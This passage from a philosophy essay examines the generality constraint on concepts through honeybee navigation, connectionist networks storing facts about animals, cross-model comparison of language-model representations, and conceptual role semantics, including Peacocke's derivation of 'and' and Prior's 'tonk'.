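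The human case also shows that the test has to apply to a kind of state, not to a whole thinker. A person who briefly sees 44 dots and 50 dots may be unable to tell which group has more, but she can easily use numerals to think that 44 is fewer than 50. Her number sense fails the strict constraint even though her arithmetic satisfies it.

### What honeybees combine

Carruthers argues that honeybees have concepts, in the sense of mental representations that are components of thoughts. His evidence comes mainly from how they find and share food. A foraging bee tracks her position by combining the directions and distances she has flown. She tells direction from the sun, whose position she has learned for each time of day, and seems to judge distance by how much scenery has moved past her.

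When a honeybee returns from a good source of food, she dances in a figure of eight on a vertical surface inside the dark hive. The angle between the vertical and her path through the middle of the figure corresponds to the angle between the sun and the food, and the number of waggles on this path indicates the distance. For example, at midday in the northern hemisphere, a path 30 degrees to the right of vertical represents a direction 30 degrees west of south.

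The dance doesn't indicate what is at the place, so the other bees learn this by sampling what the forager has brought back, which may be nectar, pollen or water. They ignore dances even for rich nectar if the place is too far away, and the forager won't dance for nectar beyond a certain distance. Carruthers concludes that both the forager and the other bees must combine a representation of the place with one of the substance.

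He also relies on an experiment that James and Carol Gould describe. Experimenters trained one group of bees to visit a weak sugar solution on a boat in the middle of a lake, and another group to visit one on the shore at the same distance from the hive. When the solutions became much stronger, both groups danced, but none of the bees that followed the dances flew across the lake. More of them made the trip as the boat moved closer to the far shore, so they weren't just unwilling to cross water. The proposed explanation is that a bee checks the dance against a mental map and rejects food in an unlikely place.

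The evidence that bees have a map is mixed. In 1986 James Gould reported that bees released at an unfamiliar point flew directly to a known food source if they could see a prominent landmark. Other scientists couldn't replicate this directly. Randolf Menzel and colleagues found in 2000 that bees which had never foraged more than a few metres from the nest could return quickly from much further away. This could be because they had a map, or because they had learned the direction home from each landmark.

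Carruthers's main argument would survive without the map. He claims that a bee must be capable of something like these two inferences:

1. Nectar is 200 metres north of the hive. I am at the hive. I want nectar. So I fly 200 metres north.
2. Nectar is 200 metres north of the hive. I am at the nectar. I want to get to the hive. So I fly 200 metres south.

The word "I" is only a convenience. Carruthers's own version uses "here" instead and doesn't credit the bee with a concept of herself. The same stored information leads to opposite flights, depending on where the bee is and what she wants. A shared representation explains this better than a sceptic's proposal of a separate mechanism for each activity, such as leaving the hive, returning to it and deciding whether to dance. Carruthers counts at least five mechanisms that the sceptic's explanation would need, each repeating much the same calculations.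 This is an argument from economy. An experiment that disrupted the representation and impaired all five activities at once would be more direct evidence.

A bee might be able to think that there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive and that the brood chamber is above her, but not that there is nectar 200 metres north of the brood chamber, because she uses the sun to represent directions outside the hive and gravity and smell inside it. Carruthers thinks a strong constraint, which requires a creature to be able to think every combination of its concepts, would count this gap against her and would probably exclude most animals from having concepts. He prefers a weak constraint, which requires only that each concept can combine with some others.

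Clapp and Duhau would excuse this gap even under the strong constraint, since a thought that mixes the bee's two systems for representing space isn't well formed in either. This is reasonable if there is independent evidence for two systems, and bees' use of different cues inside and outside the hive is some evidence. Without such evidence, a defender could explain any gap by positing another system.

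Others have criticised Carruthers from both sides. Aguilera Dreyse's *Do honeybees have concepts?* (2011) argues that bees don't satisfy the constraint, and that Carruthers hasn't met the requirements for saying which concepts they have. Weiskopf's *Concepts and the Modularity of Thought* (2010) extends the objection to Carruthers's general picture of the mind, in which many specialised modules do the thinking. It argues that no mind built this way could recombine its representations freely enough to have concepts. Calvo Garzón's *On the Cognitive Architecture of Insects and Other Information-Processing Systems* argues that if bees have minds by Carruthers's standard, then plants do too, and treats this as a reason to reject the standard. On the other side, a chapter on honeybee navigation in a collection edited by Lurz (2009) argues that bees' abilities are systematic, and that a kind of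 language of thought best explains them.

The dispute about food and places is narrower than these disagreements suggest. If Carruthers is right about the evidence, a bee can combine several substances with very many places. He estimates that she can have a few thousand beliefs. That is far more combinations than anyone could construct for Davies's creature. It would be odd to deny that she has a representation of nectar solely because she can't relate nectar to the brood chamber.

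### Thoughts without a stimulus

Camp proposed a different requirement in 2009. According to Clapp and Duhau, she holds that a creature can think a thought only if it can do so independently of any particular stimulus, so a thinker must be able to entertain many recombined thoughts when nothing in front of it is prompting them. This requirement supplements recombination because a creature might have all the parts of a new thought but combine them only when its surroundings already present that combination.

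Bees partly satisfy this requirement. A bee that follows a dance inside the hive represents nectar she can't see. The bees in the lake experiment may even have considered and rejected a place for food that they had never encountered. But a dance prompted them to consider it, and they learned what the food was from a dancer's load. None of these experiments shows a bee combining a substance with a place when nothing has just presented her with the combination.

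An experiment with rats comes closer. The rats explored a maze and found food in both a small dark room and a large white one. The next day, outside the maze, experimenters fed them in another large white room and shocked them in another small dark one. When the rats returned to the maze a day later, they went straight to the white room and avoided the dark one. They had never been shocked in the maze, so they must have combined what they knew about its layout with what they had learned elsewhere. But rats can't report what they were thinking before they reached the maze, so we can't rule out that being there prompted the combination.

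Requiring freedom from every stimulus would be too strict, because something usually prompts human thoughts too. The important difference is that a single prompt can lead a person to an enormous variety of thoughts, many of them about things that aren't present. Camp's requirement is best understood as requiring this variety.

Carruthers does not accept that such thinking should set the standard. Some psychologists distinguish a fast, automatic kind of thinking, which people share with other animals, from a slow, deliberate kind that may be distinctively human. Carruthers claims that the distinctively human kind consists of "mere faux-thoughts" by comparison, which reverses the view that only deliberate thinking uses real concepts and that animals have "proto-concepts". He and Camp could agree about everything a bee does and still disagree about whether to call it thinking. Their positions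 are therefore more useful as descriptions of two different abilities than as competing findings about bees.

### A program that fills every cell

A test of recombination can also be too easy to pass. A ten-line program can print every pairing of a thousand names with a thousand adjectives, which makes a million sentences. It has none of the gaps in recombination that pigeons and bees have, yet it seems to understand nothing.

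The program even does well by two stricter standards. The first is that each column has a shared internal cause. The program stores the word "bald" once and uses it in every sentence about baldness, so deleting that entry removes the whole column, just as losing the concept would for a person. The second is independence from stimuli, and the program needs none beyond the command to run, which is fewer than any animal needs.

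Replacing "bald" in the list with a made-up word shows the program's defect. The program runs exactly as before, because nothing in it depended on what "bald" means. It cannot detect whether Ann is bald, and printing the sentence doesn't affect anything else it does. In Evans's terms, it doesn't know what it would be for Ann to be bald.

If programmers stored "yes" or "no" with each sentence, the program could answer questions about Ann, but only by repeating what they had entered. A rule leading from "Ann is bald" to "Ann doesn't need a comb" would give "bald" a consequence that "tall" lacks, but it wouldn't give the program any knowledge of baldness or combs. If a camera changed the stored answers when Ann's hair changed, an answer could be wrong about Ann, and one mistake could lead to others. These additions change what the program's combinations depend on and lead to, but they don't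 create new combinations.

The bee has some of what the program lacks. Her information about nectar depends on where the nectar is, and it determines where she flies. Carruthers builds this into his account by requiring a creature's beliefs and desires to be separate, structured states that affect behaviour because of their structure. The program's sentences have structure, but that structure has no further effects once the program has printed them.

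The question of how much a state must do to count as a thought is separate from the question of how widely its parts recombine. One might reasonably think the program with the camera still lacks a concept of baldness, because its rules cover too little of what follows from being bald.

### What each version would demand

If recombination must come with some such use, Carruthers's weak constraint becomes a serious test. A tester has to find each supposed concept in at least two thoughts, and show that the same internal element contributes to both and affects what the system does. The hawk and beetle detector and the wasp's measurement fail this test. The bee's representation of nectar probably passes. The pigeon's number sense also passes, since the pigeon can compare 44 with most other numbers, even though it has trouble with 50. Beck's conclusion therefore depends on a stronger version of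 the constraint.

If one extra combination seems too few, a tester can adopt the requirement in Dickie's *The generality of particular thought* that a thinker be able to form a reasonable range of other thoughts. The bee still does well if the range consists of substances and places outside the hive. The number sense might pass too, because each number combines with far more numbers than it fails to combine with. But the failures follow a rule, and a tester might decide that a reasonable range has to include near neighbours.

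Camp's version requires that the system be able to form and use a wide range of combinations that its current input doesn't supply. A good experiment would teach a system two things on separate occasions and then set a problem that it can solve only by combining them, as the rats did in the maze. A language model produces nothing until it receives some text, so the tester would also have to make sure that the text didn't already contain the combination.

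The strict constraint requires a system to be able to form every combination its concepts allow, including pointless ones and ones that are hard to tell apart. The number sense fails it unless critics can redescribe the pigeon's concepts, and the bee fails it unless her two ways of representing space are separate systems. People satisfy it for close numbers only by switching from their number sense to numerals. Anyone applying the constraint to another system would likewise have to identify the kind of state being tested and show that a failure came from how those states represent things, not from a temporary fault.

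## Attributing content by the generalisations a state supports

A pigeon's trouble with 44 and 50 reveals something about its abilities. To get from there to a conclusion about content, we need some account of how abilities and content are connected. Heck offered one in 2007, starting from the question of why anyone attributes content to mental states at all. In outline, the argument is:

1. We attribute contents to mental states in order to explain what thinkers believe and do.
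2. The kind of content we should attribute to a type of state therefore depends on which generalisations are true of states of that type.
3. Beliefs satisfy the generality constraint, and perceptual states don't.
4. So beliefs and perceptual states have different kinds of content.

The conclusion is a form of the content view, since it gives only beliefs contents built from concepts.

Heck illustrates the first premise with a boy called Bob, who ran across the room because he believed that his stuffed dinosaur was on the other side. This explanation mentions what Bob believed and leaves out his neurons, and a similar one would work for anyone else who had that belief and was fond of the dinosaur.

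Heck defends the second premise against the objection that philosophers can use whatever they like to stand for contents, arguing that some choices hide the facts we want to explain. If the content of a belief were just its truth value, all true beliefs would have the same content, although they lead people to do very different things. Giving each belief its own number would keep them apart but would hide how they are related. Someone who believes that Ann is bald and that all bald people burn easily will tend to believe, if the question comes up, that Ann burns easily. If the contents of these beliefs were the numbers 12, 407 and 33, we could not tell from the numbers why the first two beliefs lead to the third. Similarly, we could label temperatures with arbitrary numbers, but the ordinary scale is better because its order matches the order from colder to hotter.

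If contents have parts, the inference about Ann is easy to understand, because "Ann" and "bald" recur in it. The generality constraint also makes sense. Heck agrees with Evans that the pattern alone isn't enough. The same abilities must be at work in different thoughts, and the device with sixteen unconnected mechanisms doesn't meet this requirement.

Heck's clearest example of content without such parts is the mental map people use to find their way around a city. Someone could describe a map of Boston in sentences, but she could take the places in any order, and nothing in the map would favour one description over another. No map is the negation of another, and no map represents that one or the other of two maps is right. People also correct maps differently from beliefs, because moving one building on a map changes its relation to many other places at once.

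### Seeing that two patches match

Whether perception resembles a map in this respect is an empirical question. Heck disclaims expertise in the psychology of vision and only suggests ways perception could fail the generality constraint. The main suggestion is that vision can represent a small, connected surface as uniform in colour but can't represent two widely separated surfaces as having the same colour.

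Grzankowski adapts this into an example with a chart of many similar colour patches. He looks at patches X and Y together and sees that they match. Patch Z is too far from X for him to look directly at both at once, so he glances back and forth and relies on memory. He can visually represent each of the three patches, and he can visually represent that X is the same colour as Y, but not that X is the same colour as Z. He can still believe that X and Z match, or wonder whether they do.

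Suppose vision can represent sameness of colour only for patches that touch. A board of 64 patches, laid out like a chessboard, contains 2,016 pairs, and only 112 share an edge. Vision could then represent only one pair in eighteen as having the same colour, while belief could represent them all.

Heck describes another difference between seeing colours and thinking about them, which doesn't depend on a missing combination. Suppose a person sees a ten-by-ten array of patches in various shades of blue, with the same shade in two opposite corners. Her experience may represent those two patches as the same shade even if she can't say whether they look the same. But if she believes that her laptop is grey and that her car is grey, she can tell just by reflecting that she believes the same thing about both. It seems to her that she is using one concept twice, and nothing similar seems to happen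 when she looks at the two patches.

### Duhau's objection

Duhau (2009), in *Conceptuality and Generality*, disputes the third premise, that beliefs satisfy the generality constraint and perceptual states don't. She argues that no plausible version of the constraint separates the two unless it is designed to do so.

Perception easily passes the weakest version of the generality constraint, which resembles Carruthers's, since someone who sees part of a wall as a certain shade of blue can presumably see another part as that shade. The strongest version requires every representation to combine with every other in any way. Belief fails this version too, because nobody can believe "Sky Mary kites run".

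Heck therefore needs an intermediate version of the constraint. Evans's wording suggests that representations of subjects have to combine with representations of predicates. Duhau objects that this takes the grammar of belief for granted, so perception fails the constraint by stipulation. She makes the same complaint about versions that restrict the constraint to suitable categories. She also considers versions based on specialised mental modules, in which a representation only has to combine with representations from some other modules. Beliefs meet this requirement, but she thinks perceptual representations do too, because they provide input to other systems and give us reasons for our beliefs.

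The charge of stipulation is the weaker part of this. The requirement about subjects and predicates may be modelled on belief, but we still have to investigate whether vision has anything like them. Similarly, biologists could model a test for gills on fish, but they would still have to look inside a whale to learn that it fails. The point about modules also conflates providing input to a system with combining with its representations. Heck suspects that a person's experiences of a blue sky and a blue sea share no element that means *blue*, and that the similarity emerges only when she forms beliefs about them. If so, perception causes beliefs about blue things without supplying any part of those beliefs.

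Duhau has a better objection, which is that the example of the patches may show only that people sometimes fail to use an ability, not that they lack it. If someone moved patch Z next to patch X, Grzankowski would see that they match, so he seems able to represent the match visually and to be prevented only by the layout of the chart. Heck could reply that beliefs about colour don't depend on layout, and that this is an important difference between believing and seeing. The difference is important, but it shows that the perceiver can exercise the ability only under certain conditions, not that he lacks it. The generality constraint doesn't specify which conditions matter.

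### Content, vehicle or type of state

Another objection is that, although beliefs recombine and perceptions don't, this shows nothing about their contents. Perhaps the vehicles of beliefs are like sentences, whose words can appear in new sentences, and the vehicles of perceptions are like pictures. Both could then have the same kind of content. This is an objection to the second premise, since a difference in vehicles would explain the difference in generalisations without a difference in content.

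Some evidence supports the idea that vision uses picture-like vehicles. Toribio, in *Compositionality, Iconicity, and Perceptual Nonconceptualism*, describes a 1960 experiment by the psychologist George Sperling that Jerry Fodor cited as such evidence. Sperling showed people three rows of four letters and digits for a twentieth of a second. They insisted that they could see nearly all the characters but could usually name no more than four. When a tone just after the display vanished indicated which row to report, they could name nearly everything in that row. Since they didn't know in advance which row it would be, they must have briefly retained almost the whole display. Fodor concluded that they retained it in a picture-like form before identifying the individual characters.

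Heck replies that vehicles can't explain generality unless their parts have meanings. Suppose a thinker has inner words that she can rearrange. Her ability to rearrange them explains why she can think that Ben is bald, but only if the words for Ben and baldness keep their meanings in the new arrangement. Toribio supports Heck, arguing that if the purpose of attributing contents is to explain behaviour, it is a mistake to treat the kind of content a state has as independent of the state's structure.

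Grzankowski agrees that inner words aren't enough. A language in the head might have a rule that allowed the word for Peter after "loves" but never before it. The meaning of each sentence would still depend on the meanings of its parts, but the thinker could think that Mary loves Peter and couldn't think that Peter loves Mary. He also accepts Heck's 2012 point that psychological laws are supposed to apply to many people, and there is no reason to assume that everyone has the same inner words.

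But Grzankowski rejects Heck's conclusion, because he thinks that differences between types of mental state can explain why thought has a generality that perception lacks. On his account, to entertain the thought that Ann is bald, a person has to think of Ann, think of baldness and take baldness to apply to Ann. Thinking of something is a mental state in its own right. For example, if someone asks you to think of a number, seven may come to mind without your judging anything about it. These abilities are enough for recombination. Seeing that two patches match may not involve thinking of either patch, which would explain why perception lacks this generality. This explanation does not require perceptions and beliefs to have different kinds of content.

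This is a good reason to doubt the second premise as Heck states it. A difference in generalisations needs an explanation, but a difference in content is only one possible explanation. But a more modest version of the premise is still defensible. To decide whether a creature has states of thinking of Ann and thinking of baldness, an investigator would still have to look at which generalisations are true of its states. If there were no such generalisations, she would have no reason to attribute any thoughts to the creature.

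### Two networks that store facts about animals

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some neural networks are in this position. Their target was everyday psychology, the practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. They claimed that it treats beliefs as separate states, each of which has a meaning and can have effects by itself.

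Two of their examples illustrate this. Henry wakes from a nap and has forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau hears that the butler spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both. In everyday psychology, we assume that there is a fact about which beliefs he used.

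Ramsey and his co-authors then trained a small network, Network A, to judge sixteen sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". They encoded each sentence as sixteen binary digits, eight for the animal and eight for the feature attributed to it. The network had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. An output near one meant "true" and an output near zero meant "false". Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for all ten true sentences and below 0.1 for all six false ones. The network also gave the right answers for two new sentences, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

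Network A's 68 weights and five biases contain everything it learned. The biases are fixed amounts added to the totals of the hidden and output units. The researchers then trained Network B in the same way on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Adding one sentence to a conventional database would leave the rest of the stored information unchanged. Network B's weights and biases differed from Network A's in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the new sentence.

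One of the two conclusions Ramsey and colleagues drew was that no separate part of either network stores the proposition that dogs have fur. Because each weight helps the network judge many sentences, they thought it made no sense to ask whether the network used that proposition on a particular occasion, as one might ask whether Clouseau used his belief about the hotel.

Ramsey and colleagues also concluded that the networks storing this proposition share no feature, describable in terms of units and weights, that could support a generalisation. Training on a few more or a few fewer sentences would produce another network that stores the proposition, but with different weights again. A discovery about one of these networks would therefore be no guide to the others. In everyday psychology, by contrast, we treat people who believe that dogs have fur as a class we can discover generalisations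 about.

They concluded only that if human memory works like these networks, there are no beliefs, just as there turned out to be no caloric, the fluid that chemists once identified with heat. Given Heck's first premise, the argument also gives a reason to doubt that networks have content. If no generalisations hold of the networks that store a proposition, attributing that proposition to them explains nothing.

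One natural response is to identify the belief with a pattern of activation. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", the values of its four hidden units form a pattern, which is a definite state of the network. Ramsey and colleagues reply that people have many beliefs they aren't using. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but a pattern of activation exists only while the network is processing the sentence. The network's disposition to produce the pattern lasts longer. But the dispositions for different sentences depend on the same weights, so one can't be active while another is idle, as can happen with Clouseau's beliefs.

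They conceded that a network might store propositions separately in a way nobody had noticed. A word processor can scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, and someone who understood the system could still delete that sentence alone. They said discovering such a code in their networks would seriously undermine the argument, but they saw no reason to expect one.

### Does a belief need a place of its own?

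Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, replies that a state can have effects without being a separate part of anything. Her example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. She says it causes the disease even if the chemical structures that make it up have no special significance in biochemistry. This gene fits her point poorly, because the mutation is a change to a single letter of DNA. A traffic jam is a better example, since it can delay an ambulance even though it doesn't exist separately from the cars.

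The comparison with traffic jams also helps answer the claim that the networks have nothing in common. Two jams may not contain a single car of the same make, and a list of their parts would reveal no shared property, but they still support generalisations, such as that buses caught in them run late. Only someone who studies traffic would see what makes them alike. Egan similarly holds that everyday psychology can group states by their causes and effects, even if a theory of networks would group them differently.

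She also doubts that beliefs come and go one at a time. If Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he has unplugged something and that nobody can call him. And she cites a simple network, described by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel, in which one can add or remove a single representation even though it is spread across the network.

Egan's own view, which she calls minimalism, is that in everyday psychology we treat beliefs as internal causes of behaviour without assuming anything about what they are made of. As evidence, she points out that six-year-olds are good at attributing beliefs but show no sign of having opinions about how the brain stores them. Minimalism still requires internal causes, so a robot that Martians steered by remote control would have no beliefs of its own guiding its movements, however human its behaviour seemed.

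In a book that Stich (1994) reviewed in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, the philosopher Andy Clark went further and denied that everyday psychology has to treat beliefs as causes in any straightforward sense. He mostly followed Daniel Dennett, for whom anything is a believer if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it has sensible beliefs and desires. Clark added two requirements to exclude remote-controlled robots and machines that look up every response in a huge table. A thinker must be able to judge that she has misapplied a concept, and she must sometimes have conscious experiences that involve it. Stich objects that his cat surely can't judge that it has misapplied a concept, but his family would vigorously deny that it therefore has no beliefs. He also complains that philosophers, himself included, had been deciding what ordinary people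 think beliefs are without empirical evidence. Egan's appeal to research on children partly answers this complaint.

Egan is more convincing about separate parts, but the argument about generalisations is harder to dismiss for these networks. Traffic jams form a useful class because they have many effects in common. All networks storing "dogs have fur" answer "true" to that sentence, but they need not have anything else in common. Network A can't conclude that dogs shed hair, or do anything else with the information. Predicting that a member of this class will answer "true" merely repeats the condition for belonging to it. A larger network, in which the same information affected many different answers, could support more interesting generalisations.

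### Comparing networks that were trained separately

Researchers can now look for common structure in large networks without matching them weight by weight. One method compares the relations among their activations. For example, a researcher could give two models descriptions of a dog, a cat and the moon, measure how similar the resulting activations are to one another within each model, and then compare the two sets of similarities.

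| Pair of concepts | Similarity in model 1 | Similarity in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Dog and moon | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Cat and moon | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The models give different scores, but the scores in the two columns have a perfect positive correlation. In this sense the models organise the three concepts in the same way, even though they could have different numbers of units and completely different weights.

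Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, applied this method to language models. They gave each model some descriptions paired with the right words, followed by a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", which should lead to "moon". They compared the activations that the models produced for many such concepts, and tested 67 models on the task.

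The models that found the right word more than 70 per cent of the time organised the concepts in similar ways, while those that found it less than half the time differed more from one another. Models whose organisation more closely matched that of Meta's LLaMA3-70B tended to be more accurate at finding the word (a correlation of 0.87) and at a range of other language and reasoning tasks (0.83). LLaMA3-70B's organisation of the concepts was stable, with a correlation of 0.97 between the organisation found with 24 worked examples in its input and that found with 120.

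There was also some resemblance to people's judgements. In one test, people looked at pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. Similarities taken from LLaMA3-70B predicted their choice 52 per cent of the time, compared with a third for guessing.

These results count against the idea that separately trained networks with the same information share no features describable in network terms, since activations and the similarities between them are such features. But Xu and colleagues studied how models represent kinds of object, while Ramsey and colleagues were discussing stored propositions. Two models could represent the same relations among dogs, cats and fish but store different answers to whether fish have eggs. The comparison also concerns activations, so it doesn't answer the objection that beliefs last when they aren't being used.

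A high correlation is also weak evidence that two models treat any one concept alike. Among 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs, and each concept appears in only 99 of them, or 2 per cent. A model could group the moon with vegetables and still match another model closely overall. To claim that two models both have the concept of the moon, a researcher needs to compare how they use that particular concept.

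A cutoff also doesn't sort the models neatly into groups. If models A and B correlate at 0.8, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C could be as low as 0.28. Comparing every model with LLaMA3-70B avoids this problem, but then the group depends on the choice of that model. A property that comes in degrees, as similarity does, can still figure in laws. Temperature also comes in degrees, and many laws connect it with other things, such as pressure and the melting of ice.

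The similarity that Xu and colleagues measured has one such connection, since it predicts how well a model will do on other tasks. This generalisation is about whole models and might hold only because larger and better-trained models are both more accurate and more alike. Explanations that mention content need generalisations about particular states, for example that whatever state represents the moon in a model will affect the model's answers about tides. Measured similarity alone doesn't establish such a class of states.

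A more demanding experiment could do so. Researchers would use most of the concepts to work out how the activations of one model correspond to those of another, and then predict which state in the second model represents the moon. They would alter that state and check whether the model's answers about tides and eclipses changed as they do in the first model. If this worked for many concepts and many models, researchers could use what they learned about a state in one model to understand the corresponding states in others, which Ramsey and colleagues said was impossible with their networks. Egan wouldn't require the states to match internally, so long as they had the same causes and effects.

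## Attributing content by the role of a state in inference

Many philosophers go further than Egan and hold that a state's causes and effects give it its content, a theory called conceptual role semantics. Suppose that seeing barriers across the Golden Gate Bridge tends to produce a certain state, which tends to lead to the thought that traffic will have to go another way. On this view, those tendencies make the state the thought that the bridge is closed. Heck used generalisations about a type of state to work out what kind of content it has, whereas a conceptual role is supposed to settle what a particular state means.

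The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* supports the theory by pointing out that someone who merely responded to red things, as a thermostat responds to temperature, wouldn't have the concept of red. She would also have to know, for example, that a red thing isn't blue and that it has a colour.

The theory also explains why people have to learn some concepts together. Nobody can define force, mass or momentum without using other terms from the group, so students learn these terms by solving problems with them. The philosopher Ned Block gives this example in an encyclopedia entry included in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*.

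### Roles that reach the world and roles that stop at the skin

Gilbert Harman's work revived the theory. In a paper excerpted in the University of Hong Kong collection, he included in a concept's role its relations to things outside the thinker, even things in the past and future. The concept of red gets its content partly from its role in seeing red objects. The concept expressed by "because" depends mainly on its role in reasoning, and Harman wasn't sure perception mattered to it at all.

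Harman assigned these roles to concepts, and only indirectly to whole thoughts. You could believe that you have bathed in Coca-Cola, though this belief has no regular use in anyone's life. It gets its content from the concepts in it, which have uses elsewhere. This fits the idea that thinkers can recombine their concepts.

Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, proposed a version of this approach with two factors. The first is a state's conceptual role, which lies entirely inside the thinker, and the second is the relation between the thinker's inner states and what they refer to. Block compared conceptual role to the culinary role of herring. Herring have many effects, but their culinary role includes only what matters to human dining. Similarly, a state's conceptual role includes only the causes and effects that matter to inference, decisions and the like.

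Block separated the factors because each can vary without the other. If he and another pedestrian both think "I am in danger of being run over", they will jump aside, although their thoughts are about different people. But if Block had forgotten who he was, he could think that Ned Block was in danger and not move. This thought would be about the same man as his thought "I am in danger" but would have a different role.

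Block doubted that Harman could explain meaning with one factor, even if that factor was a role that extends outside the body. His example uses Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where the lakes contain XYZ, a different substance that looks and behaves like water. A traveller from Earth lands in a lake there and radios home "Surrounded by water". Harman agreed with Putnam that the message is false, although the traveller's perceptions and actions at that moment are connected with XYZ. He explained this by appealing to the substance that the traveller normally uses the word "water" for. Block replied that Harman was rebuilding a theory of reference inside his theory of roles. If we remove the part of Harman's roles that lies outside the body, we are left with Block's inner roles, so the disagreement may be only verbal.

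The choice between Block's version and Harman's affects how to study a network. With Block's, an experimenter can investigate inner roles without knowing what the network is connected to, but she learns only one factor of the network's content. With Harman's, two identical copies of a network could have different concepts if one received pictures from a camera and the other received similar patterns from a random process.

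### Working out the meaning of "and"

Christopher Peacocke's *A Study of Concepts* (1992) proposes identifying a concept by its possession condition, a statement of what a thinker has to be able or disposed to do to have it. The word "and" is the best example. Ludwig (1994), in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind*, a review of the book, sets out the condition. A thinker has the concept of conjunction if she has a concept *C* for which she finds these forms of inference compelling:

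1. From the two premises *p* and *q*, infer *p C q*.
2. From *p C q*, infer *p*.
3. From *p C q*, infer *q*.

She must find them compelling because they have these forms. She must also find them "primitively" compelling, which means that she hasn't worked them out from other principles and that she can have the concept without treating their correctness as depending on anything else.

Peacocke then derives truth conditions from these inferences using what he calls a determination theory, which assigns to *C* whatever meaning makes the inferences preserve truth. There are four combinations of truth and falsity for *p* and *q*, and *p C q* could be true or false in each, so there are sixteen possible meanings. The first inference requires *p C q* to be true when both parts are true, which leaves eight. The second requires it to be false whenever *p* is false, which leaves two. The third requires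 it to be false when *p* is true and *q* is false, which leaves only "and".

The same method shows why some roles produce no meaning. The logician Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk", which has two rules: you may infer *p tonk q* from *p*, and you may infer *q* from *p tonk q*. Together, these rules let you infer any statement from any other. When *p* is true and *q* is false, the first rule requires *p tonk q* to be true and the second requires it to be false. None of the sixteen meanings satisfies both rules, so a defender of the theory can deny that "tonk" expresses a concept, even if someone is willing to make the inferences.

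Peacocke's possession conditions can involve perception as well as inference. His condition for red also mentions the circumstances in which a thinker is disposed to believe that something she sees is red. But few concepts have conditions as short as the one for "and", and most objections to conceptual role semantics concern concepts with longer conditions.

### If every inference counts

Suppose you would infer that an animal is dangerous if you knew it was a tiger, but a friend who works with very tame tigers wouldn't. If every inference matters to content, you and your friend have different concepts of a tiger. You also have different concepts of anything whose concept is inferentially connected to that of a tiger, such as a zoo. No two people draw all the same inferences, so no two people would share a concept, and a person's concepts would change whenever she learned something.

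One remedy is to count only the inferences that belong to a concept's definition. Block points out that this leaves too few inferences to distinguish some concepts. The inference from "cat" to "animal" may be part of a definition, but "dog" supports the same inference. The inference that a cat can probably purr would distinguish the two, but it doesn't look like part of a definition. Block therefore suggests replacing sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity, much as decision theorists replaced all-or-nothing belief with degrees of belief.

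Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore object that similarity of role presupposes shared concepts. To find out whether you and your friend draw the same inferences about tigers, we would have to know whether you both mean the same thing by "dangerous". Research on networks suggests that this problem can sometimes be avoided. Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2017 method that used the pattern of relations among words to match the word representations of models for different languages. The matches were good enough for translation, even though the method started with no information about which words had the same meaning. But a good overall match is still weak evidence about any one concept.

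Peacocke wants to say which inferences a thinker must accept to have a concept at all, so he needs a sharper distinction between these and other inferences. In *Unpacking a dog*, Fodor doubts that anyone can draw it. People who have the concept of a dog can usually infer that a dog bath is a bath for dogs, but they could have the concept without being able to. Someone could also stop inferring "animal" from "dog", which looks like a more essential inference, and still think about dogs. This would happen if they discovered that dogs were Martian robots, as in a world Putnam imagined. *Posséder un concept selon Peacocke* (2010) also questions the distinction between inferences that make up a concept and those that rest on factual beliefs.

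Defenders reply that every theory of meaning needs some such distinction. If "bachelor" and "unmarried man" mean the same, then "all bachelors are unmarried men" has a special status that "all bachelors are untidy" lacks. The reply is fair, but it doesn't tell us which inferences about dogs have that status. For most concepts, degrees of similarity seem the better option. We would then ask how closely a network's concept of a bridge resembles ours, instead of whether it has the concept.

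Total roles are also in tension with recombination. What people infer from "cars pollute" depends partly on what else they believe, for instance about cities. If the content of a thought included all these inferences, having the concepts of cars and of pollution wouldn't be enough to grasp it. A theorist who wants to explain generality through roles therefore has to leave some inferences out of the content.

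### Wrong inferences

People also reason badly. A gambler who has seen red come up five times in a row may infer that black is now more likely. If that inference helps to give her concept of likelihood its content, she is correctly using a slightly different concept rather than making a mistake about likelihood. Block asks whether conceptual roles should include such fallacies and says he isn't sure.

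Saul Kripke, in his interpretation of Wittgenstein, gave the objection a more general form. A person's dispositions determine how she would use a word, but not how she should use it, which depends on its meaning. Some philosophers, including Robert Brandom, respond by defining a role as the inferences a person ought to make. They must then explain what makes it true that she ought to make them. For a network, an obvious answer appeals to the people who built it or use it.

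Peacocke's account needs only the three inferences for "and" to be correct. They settle which truth function the concept stands for, and this function determines whether anything else the thinker is disposed to do with "and" is right or wrong.

Even these three inferences can look doubtful. Suppose an author is 99 per cent sure of each of the hundred claims in her book. If the claims are independent, the probability that they are all true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. She might accept every claim but refuse to accept their conjunction. Scott Soames raised a problem of this kind with Harman, who replied that people don't accept a claim just because it is highly probable. Harman also regarded the inferences for "and" as tendencies, which other considerations can override. This seems right about people, but it makes testing for the concept harder, because a single refusal to draw an inference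 no longer shows that the thinker lacks it.

### What a role leaves open about reference

Thoughts are about things, and it is hard to see how relations among a thinker's inner states could make those states about anything other than themselves. Fodor illustrated this by supposing that the meaning of "Did Napoleon win at Waterloo?" was a procedure for looking up a sentence in a library. The question would then be about a library book, not Napoleon.

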